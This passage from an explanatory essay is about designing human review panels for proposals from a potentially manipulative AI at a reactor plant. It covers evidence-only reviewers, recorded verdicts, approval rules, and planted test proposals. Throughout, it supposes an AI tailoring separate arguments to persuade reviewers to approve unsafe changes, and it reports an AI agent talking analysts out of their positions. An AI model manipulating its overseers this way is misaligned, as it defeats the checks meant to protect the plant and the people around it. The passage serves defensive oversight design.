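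This figure doesn't depend on how varied the reviewers' responses are, so it is more reliable than the 6% for a common text, but it assumes that the two reviewers fail independently. If the engineer is easiest to persuade on the proposals with the most confusing evidence, the two will fail together more often. They will never do so more than 5% of the time, because even an AI that could persuade the engineer of anything would still have to get past a reviewer it can't talk to.

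Reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A reviewer who reads the AI's summary of the cooling data is still relying on the AI's argument, even if the summary is a table. Reviewers should take their own measurements, as the independent agency in Gujarat did when it took fresh readings of the same pollutants at the same places.

An external specification, a separate statement of what a safe proposal must achieve, also helps. For the reactor, it might require the cooling system to remove heat faster than the reaction produces it, by a stated margin, at every temperature up to the limit. The plant should write the specification before the AI makes its proposal.

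Zietsman (2026) compared specifications with unaided review in three small experiments on software. In the last one, four AI models looked for planted bugs in five short programs, with five attempts at each. Every bug broke a rule of a particular industry, such as how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each found three of the bugs every time, Gemini four, and Amazon Q one. None of the models ever found the fifth bug, which broke a rule about medical billing codes. Tests written from a specification caught all five.

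A panel of these four models would have found four bugs, no more than Gemini alone. The panel would still have helped anyone who didn't know in advance which model was best, but not with a rule that none of the models knew. On the fuel program, Claude confidently stated the wrong rule and declared the code correct.

These experiments are biased towards specifications because the tests were written to catch bugs that were already known. No ordinary specification is so well targeted. The reviewers were AI models rather than people, and nobody was trying to persuade them. Zietsman calls the results directional.

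An evidence-only reviewer takes longer because they can't use the AI's explanation. They may also reject sound proposals whose purpose isn't obvious from the data. A specification covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

### A judgement recorded before contact with the source

A less demanding version asks reviewers to examine the evidence and write down a verdict before they hear from the AI. The AI then can't shape their first impression or choose their methods. According to a summary by Becker and colleagues, earlier research on numerical estimates favours a similar order, in which people first estimate independently and then discuss their estimates as equals. That research is about discussion between people, so it offers only indirect support.

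Having reviewers write down a verdict does little if the AI can talk them out of it afterwards. In Anthropic's trial, expert analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the AI agent argued for the other one. If the engineer would wrongly approve 5% of bad proposals on the evidence alone, and the AI then changed 60% of the refusals into approvals, the engineer would approve 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 62% of bad proposals. A reviewer who has a measurement to rely on may hold out better.

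The recorded verdict is far more useful if it affects the decision. The plant could treat a first refusal as final, which would make the engineer an evidence-only reviewer and bring the rate back to 5%. Less strictly, whenever someone moves from refusing to approving, it could send the proposal to a new reviewer who hasn't heard the AI. Either way, the plant learns how often the AI changes people's minds and in which direction. This takes each reviewer some extra time and requires someone to prepare a file of evidence that leaves out the AI's case.

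### How many approvals to require

The approval rule matters as much as any of these arrangements. The table below adds the operations manager to the engineer and the lawyer, with the same acceptance rates of 0.6 and 0.1. It assumes that each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of sound proposals. In the last two rows, an evidence-only reviewer who wrongly approves 5% of bad proposals replaces the manager.

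| Approvals required | Bad proposals approved, common text | Bad proposals approved, separate arguments | Sound proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three | 11.8% | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.6% | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| Evidence-only reviewer and either of the others | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Evidence-only reviewer and both of the others | 0.3% | 1.8% | 14.3% |

Majority voting is a poor defence when each reviewer hears a different argument, because a persuader that usually wins over each reviewer will nearly always win over at least two out of three. The seven-voter election from Castiglioni and Gatti had the same weakness.

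Requiring unanimous approval makes the plant refuse more sound proposals. Suppose it reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad, and the AI gives each reviewer a separate argument for each bad one. Unanimity lets through about 2 of the bad proposals, and majority voting about 6. But unanimity also refuses 141 sound proposals, while majority voting refuses 7. The plant therefore gives up about 31 sound changes for each additional unsafe one it stops. That is worthwhile if an unsafe change could cause an explosion, but makes no sense if it would only cause a misprinted label.

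When the AI uses separate arguments, the arrangement in the third row of the table is safer than ordinary unanimity and loses fewer sound proposals. One veto from a reviewer the AI can't reach protects the plant better than two extra vetoes from reviewers it can. This result depends on the evidence-only reviewer refusing no more than 5% of sound proposals. If the lack of an explanation raised this to 15%, the plant would lose about as many sound proposals as under unanimity, though it would still be much safer.

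### Measuring joint failure

An organisation could test its own panels instead of relying on invented probabilities like these. It could add flawed proposals to the normal flow of work and stop any that a panel approved before anybody acted on them. For each proposal, an AI would write one text for all reviewers and a set of separate arguments for each reviewer. One panel would see the common text, and a different panel would see the separate arguments. A small plant could use pairs of similar proposals instead.

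For each version, the plant would record how often each reviewer wrongly approved and how often all of them did so together. It would then compare the joint rate with the product of the separate rates. The table shows what the plant would find with the engineer and the lawyer from the two-reviewer model, if half of the common texts were technical and half were legal.

| Version | Engineer approves | Lawyer approves | Product of the two rates | Both approve |
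|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | 35% | 35% | 12.25% | 6% |
| Separate arguments | 60% | 60% | 36% | 36% |

When both reviewers read the same text, they fail together about half as often as the product of their individual failure rates predicts, which is the benefit of using different reviewers. When each reviewer gets a separate argument, they fail together as often as the product predicts. The joint failure rate also rises from 6% to 36%, so the plant needs to compare the joint rates as well. If it compared each rate only with the product, it might conclude from the reviewers' independence that there was no problem.

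About 28 planted proposals of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 7.5% and 9%, as in the earlier example of reviewers who respond almost alike, it would take about 5,300 of each to have the same chance.

Showing that joint failure is rare takes many trials, even if the panel never fails. If the panel rejects all n planted proposals, the joint failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence.

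| Joint failure rate to rule out | Planted proposals needed, with no joint failures |
|---|---|
| 3% or more | 99 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

At five planted proposals a week, the last row would take more than eleven years. The plant could measure each reviewer's failure rate much sooner and multiply the rates, but it would then be assuming the independence it set out to test. Several plants with similar panels could pool their results, or a plant could use unusually difficult flaws so that joint failures happen often enough to count. Using difficult flaws would show which arrangement works better, but not how often the panel fails on ordinary proposals.

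The results also depend on how hard the test AI tries to persuade reviewers, because more persuasive arguments would win more approvals. Reviewers who know that some proposals are tests will probably read all of them more carefully. The auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position, since they knew that an agency would repeat one reading in five. The extra care makes the plant safer, but the measured failure rate may no longer be accurate if the plant stops testing.
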